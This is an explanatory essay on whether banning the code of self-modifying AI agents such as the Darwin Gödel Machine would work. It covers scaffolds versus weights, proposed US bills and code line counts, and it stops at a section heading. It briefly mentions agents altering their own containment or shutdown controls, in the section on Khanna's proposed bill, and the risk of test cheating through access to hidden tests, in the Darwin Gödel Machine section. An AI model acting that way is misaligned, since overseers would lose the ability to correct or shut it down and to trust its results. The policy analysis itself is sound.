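# Banning self-modifying agent code when AI coding models can rewrite it

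## Agents, scaffolds and proposals to ban self-improving AI

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that edits its own program code to do better at later tasks. Researchers have built and published several, including the well-known Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself and tests the results. In 2026, members of the US Congress began proposing bans on self-improving AI. One narrow way to implement such a ban would be a code ban, which would prohibit publishing, holding or using a particular agent's codebase (the files that make up its program). The obvious objection is that the code is short, a coding model can rewrite it on request, and the worrying ability comes from another part of the system that the ban wouldn't cover.

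### The parts of an agent

The agents discussed here are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its replies depend on its weights, the numbers (usually billions) that it learns in training. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying one is cheap because the weights are only files. Ordinary use does not change the weights.

A model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. Developers therefore wrap it in an ordinary program called a scaffold, which many sources call a harness. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, carries out its requests, stores its notes and controls when the model runs again. A tool is any action the scaffold makes available to the model, such as running a command or editing a file. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

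Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer enters two discount codes, and the owner hands the bug to an agent. The work might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, some standing instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a command that searches the shop's code for the word "discount".
3. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, which is three file names.
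4. The model asks for one of the files, and the scaffold returns its text.
5. The model finds a loop that stops after the first code, writes a corrected version, and asks the scaffold to save it and run the shop's tests.
6. One test fails. The scaffold returns the error message, the model revises its correction, and this time the tests pass. The model replies that it has finished, and the scaffold ends the loop.

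The model has no memory of its own between these steps, so a typical scaffold sends it the full record so far with each call, and the model produces the next step from that.

Nothing in this example is self-modification, although the agent wrote code from start to finish. It changed the shop's program and left its own alone. Suppose instead that its search tool kept returning hundreds of useless matches, and that it wrote a better search tool and saved it into its scaffold for the next job. That would be self-modification. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of such systems, draw the line in the same place. For them an agent counts as self-evolving only if it meets four conditions:

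- The change affects a component of the agent, and not just the program it is working on.
- The system generates the change from its own coding experience and feedback.
- The agent keeps the change and actually uses it in later work.
- The later work goes better than it did before the change.

The first condition excludes AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, because its search improves the programs it produces, not the agent that produces them. The last condition is the hardest to meet because an agent can keep saving edits without improving. A lesson from one bug may be wrong for the next, and passing the tests on the current task doesn't show that the agent has improved.

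### Three things called self-improvement

Zhou and colleagues write an agent as A = (S, H, θ), where S is its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), H is its architecture (the harness, the workflow and the way several agents divide the work) and θ is its weights. S and H together are roughly what most people mean by the scaffold. After a task, an update procedure uses the current agent, the record of what it did and the feedback it received to propose a new A. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes whatever check the system applies.

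The formula is the same whichever part changes, which may be one reason the term "self-improvement" covers activities that differ greatly in cost and in who can do them.

Editing the scaffold changes S or H but not θ. Zhou and colleagues cite Gödel Agent, which modifies its own implementation, and Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools for itself partway through a task. The changes are ordinary code and text that a person can read and often undo. The experimenter has to pay to run a model but not to train one.

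Retraining changes the model's weights, θ. Systems such as SWE-RL and Agent-RLVR use coding feedback to update the weights, making behavior that led to good results more likely. This requires access to the weights and the hardware to train them. Zhou and colleagues point out that a lesson stored in the weights can influence more decisions and is harder to trace or reverse.

Automating AI research is a much larger undertaking. AI systems take over the work of an AI laboratory, including the experiments and the code for training the next model, and the improvement usually appears in a successor, not in the system that did the work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, identifies this as an especially consequential use of AI to watch. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines what might happen if the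 automation became complete. Its central argument is that laboratories could soon afterward run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would speed up progress without waiting for new factories. The paper then uses an economic model of opposing forces to examine whether progress would keep accelerating. Scaffolds are only one of the things it lists that automated researchers could improve, alongside network architectures, training methods and data.

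Writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen cites an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

"Recursive self-improvement" strictly means AI that builds better AI, which then builds better AI itself. This could happen through changes to scaffolds, weights or both. A code ban covers only scaffolds, one at a time. It would make the text of S and H illegal to hold but leave the weights θ unchanged. Laboratories retrain their models with other software, and they can automate research with scaffolds they have never published. If the concern is automated research at the largest companies, a ban on one public codebase would do little to prevent it.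 The ban would have more effect on people outside those companies who run a published agent, and what they can do depends on how they get their model.

### Hosted and open-weight access

One of the two usual ways to get a model is to use a hosted one, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. The customer's scaffold sends text over the internet and receives text back. The developer can keep logs, refuse certain requests, close an account or withdraw the model. Customers can edit their scaffolds freely, but they cannot change the weights unless the developer sells a service that adjusts a copy for them.

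The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can run the model on their own or rented machines and, with enough computing power, retrain it. Nobody else sees their requests unless they share them. The developer can stop distributing the weights but cannot recall copies that people already have.

A company that hosts a model can refuse a request to rebuild a banned agent, but it can't when people run an open-weight model themselves. At least one bill in Congress would regulate open release itself. Sen. Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in September 2025, would set up an evaluation program for advanced AI in the Department of Energy, and its definition of "deploy" includes releasing a system as open source. The bill concerns advanced AI systems in general, not agent code.

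### What members of Congress have proposed

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such systems. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

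The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. According to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026), the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (steps of arithmetic), and afterwards any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department. The threshold counts computation used in training. Editing a scaffold involves no training, so an agent could rewrite its own code any number of times without moving its model closer to the threshold.

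The bill would cover scaffolds, if at all, through its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that the list has six traits and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), is a system's capacity to modify its own functions. The Next Web, relying on a section-by-section summary, describes that trait more mildly as a warning sign to watch for. The stricter account is probably more accurate, because Schlangen quotes the text of the bill.

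Read literally, the trait of modifying one's own functions fits a self-modifying agent very well, but much depends on what counts as the "system". If it is the whole agent, a hobbyist who connects a short self-editing program to a hosted model possesses a forbidden system. If it is only the model, the hobbyist may not, because the weights never change. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" does not help settle this, since the bill uses it only once and does not define it, according to Reason.

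Schlangen's larger complaint is that the list covers AI already in use. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, since the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which is close to the wording of the first trait. Roll Call reports that Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that could be true even if the bill outlawed the leading ones.

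The bill has not become law. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress, which might attract some Republicans. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the September bill, according to Reason. The term therefore remains undefined.

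Rep. Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act targets self-improvement more directly. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes it from a summary that Khanna gave CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and any model that, without human direction, alters its basic goals or the controls meant to contain it or shut it down. Both bans would last until federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had given its approval. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and there would be independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Khanna appears not to have introduced the bill as of early December 2026, so its exact wording is unknown. The summary uses the word "models", which, read strictly, would exclude an agent whose model stays the same while its scaffold changes. But containment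 and shutdown controls are often in the scaffold, and an agent that rewrote those might well fall under the ban.

Other proposals are less sweeping. Reps. George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The bill would not prohibit anything, but federal evaluators could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work they complete without human review. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Sherman proposed widening a definition in a House bill to cover AI processes with "indicator properties of ambition", including recursively self-improving AI.

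As far as published texts and reports show, none of these proposals singles out a particular agent codebase. Each applies to what a system can do, the computing power used to train it, or the conduct of the people running it. No federal law now in force appears to name a codebase either, though state and foreign laws might differ. A ban on specific code is therefore hypothetical, or at most one possible way to carry out a broader ban. It is not far-fetched, however. A department ordered to stop anyone from possessing a system that can modify its own functions might start with the public code of a known self-modifying agent, which is much easier to find than a capability. Officials could order websites to take the files down without knowing who had run them or with which model.

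## The argument that a code ban would be futile

Suppose officials did order one self-modifying agent's code off the internet. A critic could object that the order would change very little, for these reasons:

1. The banned code is short.
2. A capable coding model can regenerate it cheaply. Regeneration means writing a new program that does the same job, without copying the old files.
3. With the same weights, the regenerated scaffold performs about as well as the original.
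4. The people whom the ban is meant to stop have access to such a model.

Therefore the ban barely changes who can do what.

The first premise matters only as a reason to believe the second. Short programs are usually easy to write, but not always. A twenty-character password is very short, yet a coding model can't recover one that has been lost. A scaffold could be similarly hard to rewrite if its few lines record the result of a long and expensive search for instructions that work. The second premise also assumes that somebody can still give the coding model a specification, a description in words of what the program must do. When researchers have published an agent, the accompanying paper often supplies much of that specification, and a code ban would not restrict the paper.

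The regenerated program will not have the same text as the old one, but it only has to be a functional equivalent, meaning that it behaves the same for the purpose at hand. A program that works about as well on each step can still do much worse on a long task, because small differences add up. Suppose a task has 200 steps, every step must succeed, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will finish about 82 percent of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time will finish about 37 percent.

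The fourth premise is easier to satisfy than it looks. An agent's code does nothing without a model, so anyone the ban would stop from running the agent must already have access to one. That model might be too weak to write the code, or the company hosting it might refuse the request, but a different model could write it. Someone could get the code from a strong hosted model in one sitting and then use it for months with a weaker open-weight model.

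### Where the argument comes from

No author appears to have set out all four premises together, so this version is a reconstruction. The complaint in Reason about the Sanders–Casar bill is the opposite one, that the bill covers too much rather than too little.

*On AutoGPT* (2023), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, comes closer. AutoGPT was an early agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to set itself tasks, put them in order and carry them out. It quickly became the top project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Mowshowitz reports that a venture capitalist who did not code had the idea for a similar program, BabyGPT, and got GPT-4 to write it. So more than three years ago, a model wrote an agent from a description, which is similar to regeneration. Mowshowitz concluded that there was no way to stop people from turning models into agents by wrapping code around them.

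The same article gives some reason for caution. AutoGPT had accomplished almost nothing at that point because it kept going off task or getting caught in loops, and the ease of writing an agent that barely works is little evidence that a good one is easy to write. Mowshowitz also distinguishes things a person with no coding experience can do in a day from things that require "the whole internet tinkering at this for years", and places the ability to hold on to a goal reliably in the second group. If the worrying part of an agent took that much work, a coding model might not reproduce it on request, although anyone starting again could use what the tinkerers had learned.

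Another part of the argument appears in the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In a discussion of whether publishing information about agents is dangerous, one commenter suggested first asking what people would have built anyway. The commenter thought, for example, that somebody was always going to build ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. The same test applies to a code ban, which has an effect only on programs that people would not soon have written for themselves. The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance exactly what people would have built.

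### What a scaffold adds and what it costs to replace

The argument that a ban would be futile depends on how easily someone can recreate a scaffold. It doesn't require all the capability to lie in the weights, because a scaffold can add capability and still be easy to recreate.

Both questions came up in the discussion under Christiano's post. One commenter knew of no natural task on which dividing the work among sub-processes beat a well-written prompt. Another pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, whose developers had tested the parts of its scaffold and found that they mattered. The first commenter accepted the example but added that getting such systems to work seemed "very fiddly". Voyager's test results are evidence about what its scaffold adds. The fiddliness, if real, is evidence about the cost of building another. A scaffold can fall anywhere in this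 table:

| | Easily recreated | Hard to recreate |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds little** | The ban removes something unimportant, and only briefly. | The ban removes something unimportant for a long time. |
| **Adds a great deal** | The ban removes something important, but only briefly. | The ban removes something important for a long time. |

A code ban can achieve much only if the scaffold adds a lot to what the model can do and is hard to recreate. AutoGPT met neither condition in 2023.

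*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which capable models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, producing large and reliable gains. The tasks included puzzles about what one character believes about another's beliefs. The stronger model works out the structure of the task once and puts it into code, which the weaker model can use with little compute. If officials banned one of these scaffolds, anyone with access to the stronger model could simply ask for another. However, such puzzles are very different from the work of a coding agent.

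Locus, a scaffold from the company Intology, directs a model through AI research. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports Locus's results on PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model by training it further. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1 percent without a special scaffold and 44.7 percent with Locus, which put it ahead of the more capable Claude Fable 5 at 41.8 percent. Locus therefore substantially improves performance on the kind of work that worries the sponsors of the bills in Congress. The scores don't show whether a competitor could write an equivalent in an afternoon or would need months of experiments.

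Other work also counts against the idea that an agent's ability lies entirely in the model's weights. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper, argues that the scaffold often affects performance on long tasks more than the choice of model does. This claim covers only leading models of comparable ability, which makes it less surprising, since similar models won't differ much. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to do without a scaffold what another model did with one. Models of the same size fell short, but larger models, longer written reasoning or simpler scaffolds could narrow or close the gap. Even if both papers are right and the scaffold is important, a ban on it fails if a coding model can write another one within a day.

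### If the code vanished, or the weights

If every copy of one self-modifying agent's code vanished, the model would still be available, as would the papers about the agent and the people who had used it. One of those users could describe the agent to a coding model, test the code it returns and ask for corrections. If the argument's premises hold, that user would soon have a working replacement.

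If the old agent had been running for weeks, it had probably made many edits to itself, and the replacement will still lack them. The owner can let the replacement improve itself again, but will have to pay for the model's work a second time and may not get the same improvements.

If the code survived but one model's weights vanished, the user could change a setting and connect the agent to a rival model, perhaps with some loss of quality. If every copy of every capable model vanished, the scaffold would still start up, assemble its instructions and send them, but it would get no reply. Getting a model back would take a new training run, with the necessary data, chips and specialist staff, and the surviving code would be almost no help.

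This comparison is a little unfair because it removes one scaffold in the first case and all the models in the second. But the result is much the same if every scaffold vanishes, since a person could still ask a model for the code, paste it into a file by hand, and have a simple scaffold again. Scaffolds without models can't produce anything comparable.

These cases compare only how hard the scaffold and the weights are to replace. A scaffold that a coding model can quickly rewrite may still be essential to the agent. The cases also don't show that weights are easy to control, since people who had already downloaded a banned model would still have its weights.

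### What "futile" could mean

A critic who calls a code ban futile might mean that it would have no effect, cause only a delay, or target the wrong thing. The four premises don't support these claims equally.

These points give the least support to "no effect", because they concern what people can do, not what they will do. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends a much broader ban on research into more powerful AI algorithms. It estimates that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations. Police and intelligence agencies could then pursue the rest, who would also lose most of their academic funding. The number is a guess by people who want a ban, but most people don't break serious laws just because they could. *What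 could a policy banning AGI look like*, a question on the forum LessWrong, adds that researchers like to publish and to feel that society approves of their work. A ban could therefore slow them down even if they could evade it.

This reply is weaker for a code ban than for a research ban. A researcher who continues forbidden research is breaking the law, but a programmer who has a model write a functional equivalent of a banned codebase may not be, if the law covers only the original. Lawmakers could outlaw equivalents too, but officials would then have to judge programs by their behavior instead of checking for a known set of files. Even a clear prohibition may achieve little in practice. One person answering the LessWrong question recalled that people exported software with strong encryption even when export rules made it illegal.

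The claim that a ban would only cause a delay is closer to what the four premises establish, but it's a criticism only if the delay is short or nobody can use the time. An afternoon would be worthless, but a year might be valuable to people writing safety rules. Some proposed bans, including Rep. Ro Khanna's, are meant to be temporary.

Delay can also do harm. Mowshowitz warned of an "agent overhang", in which people hold off from building agents while the underlying models keep improving. When they finally build them, very capable agents arrive all at once, and society has had no practice with weaker ones. But this objection is in tension with the regeneration argument, because if anyone can rebuild a banned scaffold in a day, the ban won't delay agents long enough to create much of an overhang.

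A ban is aimed at the wrong thing if it would fail even with perfect compliance. For example, banning one public codebase would not address concerns about automated research at the largest laboratories, even if the banned code were impossible to recreate. If lawmakers are instead worried about amateurs running one particular agent, its code is a sensible place to start, and the question is again how long the amateurs would need to replace it.

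### Capability gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI, provide evidence for both sides. Their position paper, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, criticizes the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do. Regulators who rely on it may test a model before release and miss what people later do with it. The paper describes three sources of improvement outside the base model:

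- **Inference gain** comes from using more computing power when the model answers. With a technique of this kind, a small Qwen model performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
- **Systems gain** comes from scaffolds, tools and other additions after the standard training. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers.
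- **Asset gain** comes from things that few people have, such as classified data or specialized hardware. The paper says its size is hard to estimate because outsiders can't test it.

Systems gain directly challenges the claim that all capability lies in the weights, and it makes a rule about scaffolds look less misdirected. Goemans and colleagues think that most systems built on leading models don't meaningfully extend what AI can do, but that a few do, and that a government might reasonably want to regulate those. They also say that a model's performance depends strongly on finding the best scaffold, which its own developer may fail to do before release. This casts doubt on the third premise, because a coding model could produce a good agent that lacks whatever made the banned one exceptional.

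On the cost of recreation, however, the paper mostly favors the futility argument. Systems gains are often cheap compared with training, and once people know the recipe for a scaffold it "proliferates freely", unlike a proprietary model. This supports the second premise and is a particular problem for a ban on public code, because by the time officials can name the codebase, its recipe has probably already spread. The problem wouldn't arise with a scaffold whose design a company had kept secret. Goemans and colleagues also concede that complicated scaffolds take expertise and computing power to build and test, though they cite groups with few resources that have done so. A coding model can supply some of the expertise, but testing still costs money.

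Inference and asset gains also limit the third premise. Two people with the same weights and scaffold can get different results if one can afford many more calls to the model. And if an agent owed its success to classified data, no coding model could recreate that data from a description. But a code ban wouldn't control computing power, and it would control the data only if the data were in the banned files.

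Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still sets the limit, since many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can reach dangerous outcomes as widely available capabilities improve, even if the best systems get no better. That is a reason to care about scaffolds, but it doesn't make a ban on one codebase more effective. They instead propose that companies offering systems much more capable than their base models should evaluate those systems and reduce the risks. They also want model developers to watch GitHub and benchmark leaderboards for new techniques and retest their models when one appears. Developers would then run new safety tests after a powerful scaffold was published, whether or not anyone took it down.

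## What the code of a self-modifying agent does, and how long it is

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a fair test of the premise that the banned code would be short, because it is public and well known, and officials looking for a codebase to ban would probably find it early. It is named after the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove mathematically that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a trial. Their system changes the agent's code, runs the new version on programming tasks, and records how many the agent solves.

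### One full cycle

The starting agent was deliberately simple. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only show or overwrite whole files. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent receives the code of an open-source project and a report of a real problem with it. Hidden tests then check the agent's repair.

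The system keeps an archive of the working agents it has produced. At first the archive holds only the starting agent. Each cycle begins with a random draw from the archive to choose a parent, and an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favors high scorers, and the second favors agents that the search has not yet explored much. For example, an agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once it has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, which is only about twice as high. Weak agents therefore still get a turn now and then.

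The next step is to diagnose what the parent did badly. In the experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did this because it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time, although Zhang and colleagues describe the parent as analyzing its own test logs. o1 received the parent's code, the log of a task the parent had failed, the attempted repair, and the hidden tests with their results. It then had to propose one general improvement and write it up as a GitHub issue, as if for a human programmer. Access to the hidden tests could have let the system cheat by copying answers into the agent's code, but the researchers inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

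The parent handles the issue like any other programming job, except that it edits its own code. The edited version is its child. One child, for instance, gained the ability to view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file.

The child then attempts ten tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get a further 140. The system discards any child that no longer runs or can no longer edit code, since it could never modify itself again. Every other child enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run entered the archive. Two ancestors of the final best agent scored worse than their own parents, so a rule against keeping such children might have ended that line.

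The models' weights stayed frozen, and the agents could not edit the outer loop, which is the program that chooses parents, runs the tests and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite the script that trains its model, but they did not try this.

### What 80 cycles achieved

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the starting agent. A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in six programming languages. Claude still edited the agents, but OpenAI's o3-mini solved the exercises. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

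These figures are now out of date. According to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, the developers of four well-known agents were reporting between 69 and 78 percent on SWE-bench Verified by spring 2026. But in April 2025, 50 percent was a respectable score. The best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, which was designed by humans and used the same Claude model, solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 tasks. All 200 tasks came from three Python projects, which is a narrow basis for claims about coding in general.

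Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system, each with one element changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of the exercises, so they differ from the full-benchmark figures above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
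| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows the results without self-improvement in the strict sense. The system still produces better agents, but those agents never take over the editing. This version gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, so trial and error by an unchanging editor accounts for much of the result. Letting improved agents edit themselves added the other 11 points. Removing the archive reduced the gain far more, because one bad edit could then spoil everything that came after it.

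Some of these differences could be luck. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point advantage is probably real. The paper reports no repeat runs on SWE-bench, where one run cost about $22,000.

The archive and the rule for choosing parents are in the outer loop, which the agents couldn't change. Someone who copied only the best agent's files would get a better coding agent, but would also need the outer loop to continue the search that produced it. Later researchers have improved the search. For example, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang and colleagues, describes a system that outperformed earlier ones with less computing time.

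### Whether the gains carried over to other models

A banned codebase would matter more if its improvements still worked after the user switched to a newer model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the starting agent and the best evolved agent with other models.

On SWE-bench, the gains carried over well to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the successor to the model used in the search, solved 19.0 percent of the tasks with the starting agent and 59.5 percent with the evolved one. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. On Polyglot, the gains barely carried over. The evolved agent had more than doubled o3-mini's score, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues count the Polyglot results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but gains of little more than a point seem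 too small to support that. The evolved scaffold may mostly have made up for a weakness of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

They also tested each agent on the other's benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot. That agent transferred less well, scoring 24.5 percent on SWE-bench against the starting agent's 20.0 percent. Together, these tests suggest that a scaffold can remain useful when the model changes, but that someone who copies it may not get the same benefit.

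### Two other self-modifying agents

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a similar system at about the same time. It also edited its own Python code without changing the model's weights, and it mostly used the same Claude model. Its search was simpler, because the best agent so far always made the next edit. Test score counted for half of an agent's ranking, and cost and speed for a quarter each. The fourth row of the table above shows the result of Zhang and colleagues' attempt to reproduce this approach in their own system.

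The starting agent was more elaborate than theirs. It could hand parts of a job to three helper agents, and a separate overseer checked about every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or off task. Over 15 rounds of editing, its score on a sample of 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 percent to a peak of 53 percent. Progress was uneven, with scores of 47 percent in round 9, 27 percent in round 13 and 53 percent in round 14. With only 50 tasks, each is worth two percentage points, so some of this movement is probably noise.

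Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, this agent began with an editor that could only overwrite whole files, and it soon wrote itself a better one. So part of the improvement in both cases came from fixing an obvious weakness in the starting scaffold. An agent that starts with good editing tools, as most do today, would gain less from the same changes.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent gained little on tests of mathematics and science questions, where handling files hardly matters. The o3-mini model alone scored 87 percent on mathematics and 79 percent on science, while the complete starting agent averaged 76 percent across the two. In many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps the agent later added to its scaffold interrupted the model's own reasoning.

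Live-SWE-agent writes its new tools much sooner, partway through a task. Changes made this early can address a problem the agent has just met, but Zhou and colleagues point out that they may rest on incomplete evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs at least ten tasks before it accepts an edit, whereas a tool written mid-task is first tested when the agent uses it.

This design complicates a code ban because some of the code the agent runs is not in the published files. The model writes that code new for each job. The files only have to give the model a way to make and run tools, which takes very little code.

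### Counting the lines

The appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* prints the six code changes that led from the starting agent to the best SWE-bench agent, and the line numbers in them show how long the main files are. The file with the agent's main procedure grew from 203 lines to 347, and the file editor grew from 155 to 242. A third file, which sends messages to the model and runs the tools it requests, had at least 269 lines and gained 77 more. Together, the three files grew from at least 627 lines to at least 935.

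The jump from 20 to 50 percent took about 300 additional lines of program code and roughly 200 lines of new tests. Two of the six changes improved the editor. Another made the agent summarize its earlier work when the record became too long for the model. The other three made the agent try again if it had changed only tests, produce up to three candidate repairs and choose among them, and show the model its earlier attempts when asking for a new one. The starting code already included a function for choosing between tied candidates, which the later changes used.

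These counts leave out the prompts, the command tool, helper functions and the outer loop. The loop's published pseudocode takes up less than half a page, although a working version also has to run several agents at once and keep records. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository on GitHub contains all of these parts, along with benchmark code, tests, old logs and scripts for drawing graphs. To use it, a user must also download SWE-bench, install Docker (software that runs programs in isolation from the rest of the computer) and a set of Python libraries, and supply keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted models.

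mini-SWE-agent, from the team behind the early coding agent SWE-agent, is smaller still. Its only tool is the command line. The *mini-swe-agent* project page gives its length as 100 lines of Python, plus another 100 for the environment, the connection to the model and the script that starts it. Barbaste and colleagues put its main source tree at about 5,000 lines, presumably because that includes support for other models, environments and ways of running it. The program's length can reasonably be given as 100, 200 or about 5,000 lines, depending on what is counted.

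| Code | Approximate lines | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 100 | The agent's core |
| mini-SWE-agent | 200 | The core, environment, model connection and start script |
| Best Darwin Gödel Machine agent | At least 935 | Three main files |
| mini-SWE-agent | 5,000 | Main source tree |
| Aider, Mistral Vibe | 20,000–40,000 | Main source tree |
| OpenHands, Pi | 80,000–110,000 | Main source tree |
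| Claude Code, OpenCode | 500,000 or more | Main source tree |
| OpenAI's Codex | 1.1 million | Main source tree |

The figures for whole source trees show only the order of magnitude, because the agents are written in different programming languages, some of which need more lines for the same job.

Most of the code in the large products has little to do with completing a task. Barbaste and colleagues found that it mainly serves safety, the user interface and extensions. About three-fifths of OpenCode's code, excluding tests, consists of the programs through which people and other software use the agent. Codex has hundreds of thousands of lines for features such as connections to other programs, plugins and voice.

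The central loop is often simple even in popular agents. Rombaut (2026) found in *Inside the Scaffold* that eight of 13 open-source coding agents run on an ordinary "while" loop, which repeats the same steps until a signal to stop. The agents had between 0 and 37 tools, but these counts exaggerate their differences, because one agent's single command tool can do the work of several specialized tools in another. Some agents have more complicated designs. Moatless Tools searches a tree of possible repairs with a method also used in game-playing programs, and keeps track of changes in memory so that it can move between branches. A description of mini-SWE-agent would not be enough to reproduce this design.

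Barbaste and colleagues conclude that a more sophisticated loop does not predict a better benchmark score. In the spring 2026 figures, mini-SWE-agent solved at least 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 77.6 percent for the far larger OpenHands. These scores are good evidence that a small scaffold can do well, but not that the two scaffolds are equally good, because the developers ran them with different models. Rombaut avoids comparing scores for this reason. SWE-bench also can't measure the value of code that requires permission before running a dangerous command, or that lets an agent resume a long job after a crash.

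### Where "a few thousand lines" is true

People who call these agents short usually put them at "a few thousand lines". That is probably about right for a research agent such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, if it covers the agent, its prompts and tools, and the outer loop. The agent's core alone can fit into a few hundred lines. A large commercial product is a hundred or more times longer than the estimate, although a person who wanted only the ability to edit code and run tests could leave most of that product out.

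The codebase does not contain everything the system needs to improve itself. It leaves out the models' weights and most of the evaluator, which is the set of tests a self-improving system uses to decide whether a change was an improvement. Those tests come from SWE-bench, which other people did the work of assembling. Without it or something like it, the outer loop could not distinguish a good edit from a harmless one. A ban on the agent's repository would leave SWE-bench available to anyone building a replacement.

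The line count also leaves out the work of working out which lines to write. The 300 lines that separate the best agent from the starting one took 80 attempts over about two weeks to find. Anyone can now read them in the paper's appendix, so someone rebuilding this particular agent would not have to repeat the search.

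## Rebuilding a program with a coding model

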